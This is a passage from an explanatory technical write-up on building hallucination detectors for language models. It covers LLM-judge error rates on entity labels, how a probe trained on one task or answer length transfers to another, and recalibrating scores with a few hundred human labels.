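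The developer can make marking easier still by asking the model for only a name or date, which removes the added details that judges often reject. However, p is defined for a particular prompt, and a model may be more or less accurate when it has to answer so briefly. Targets built with this prompt are unbiased for a system that uses the same prompt, but not necessarily for one that lets the model explain its answer.

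### Long answers

A long answer can contain many true statements and one false one, so a single verdict on the whole answer gives little information. Some systems split the answer into separate claims and search for evidence on each. Checking even one sentence this way can take many searches, because it may contain many claims and each claim needs several searches.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, checked only entities, such as names, dates and citations. They had Claude 4 Sonnet find the entities in each answer, search the web and label each one as supported, unsupported or lacking sufficient information. They counted the last two labels as hallucinations. This method is therefore likely to mark true details wrong when they are hard to find online, a systematic error that depends on how obscure the subject is.

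A human annotator who searched the web independently agreed with 84% of these labels in a sample of 50, though with so small a sample the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. In a second test, known errors were inserted into reworded Wikipedia passages. The judge caught 729 of the 904 errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities, so its false-positive rate a is 0.158 and its miss rate b is 0.194.

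With these rates, labeling whole answers would not work. If an answer contains 20 correct entities and the judge errs on each independently, the judge flags at least one of them 97% of the time. A developer who rejected any answer with a flagged entity would give a verdict of 1 to nearly every perfect answer of this length.

The share of flagged entities is a better target. Its expected value is 0.158 + 0.648s, which is the earlier formula with s, the true share of wrong entities, in place of p. An answer with 10% wrong entities therefore has an expected flagged share of 0.22. The developer can invert the formula to estimate s if a and b are the same for all entities, which is doubtful if the judge errs more on obscure ones. This target estimates how much of an answer is wrong, rather than the probability that the answer is wrong.

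Checking entities misses some errors, such as when an answer names two real people and a real company but is wrong about which of them founded it. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that their judge sometimes labels a whole phrase when it cannot assign the error to one entity.

Supplying a document removes the need for a web search, but long answers are still hard to mark. Individual TRIVIA+ annotators often made mistakes even with the document.

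### Training on checkable tasks and using the detector elsewhere

A developer could avoid most judge errors by training the detector only on tasks whose answers can be checked reliably, then using it on other tasks. This works only if hidden states differ between correct and incorrect answers in much the same way on both kinds of task.

A detector trained on tasks with checkable answers may not work on other tasks. Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that detectors trained on one dataset failed to generalize to others. They concluded that models have several signals of truthfulness, which differ between tasks, rather than a single universal one. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) saw a similar drop when a model trained to predict whether it would answer trivia questions correctly did much worse at predicting whether it would fill in missing words correctly.

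Newer results are more encouraging. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on entities in factual text and tested them on MATH, a set of competition problems. These are the AUROC scores for detecting wrong solutions:

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.845 | 0.864 |
| Probe with small trained changes to the model | 0.885 | 0.875 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.852 | 0.793 |

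The probes were not trained on any maths, yet they did about as well on it as semantic entropy or better. They probably learned something about the model's confidence that is not limited to names and dates. But they transferred from facts, which are hard to check, to maths, which is easier to check. A developer who wants to avoid judge errors needs transfer from maths to facts, which this result does not guarantee.

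Obeso and colleagues also compared short and long factual answers, and this time they tested the useful direction, from short to long. On long answers, linear probes trained on short TriviaQA answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones. Adding more short examples improved both kinds of score but did not close the gap. On short answers, probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 of those trained on short ones.

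Part of the 0.10 gap may come from the judge. Claude labeled the long answers used for both training and testing, so a probe trained on long answers could score higher by learning Claude's labeling mistakes, such as flagging obscure but true names. A probe trained on short answers has less opportunity to learn these mistakes, so it would score lower even if it were equally good at finding real errors. A test set of long answers labeled by people would show how much of the gap is real.

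Labels may be easier to reuse across models than across tasks. When Obeso and colleagues used a probe built on one model to score another model's answers, its AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than that of the answering model's own probe. That result applies to finished answers. Before generation, the target is a particular model's error rate on a question, which can differ greatly between models, so soft targets from one model are biased for another.

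Even a detector that ranks answers well on a new task may give the wrong probabilities, because error rates differ widely between tasks. On SimpleQA, for example, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. A probe that made it abstain when the risk of hallucination looked high raised its accuracy on the questions it still answered. But Obeso and colleagues report that meaningfully reducing hallucinations this way also removed about half of the correct answers.

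A developer who trains on checkable tasks therefore still needs people to label some answers from the task where the detector will run. Labels for a few hundred randomly chosen answers would show whether the detector's ranking holds on that task and, if it does, would be enough to recalibrate its scores.
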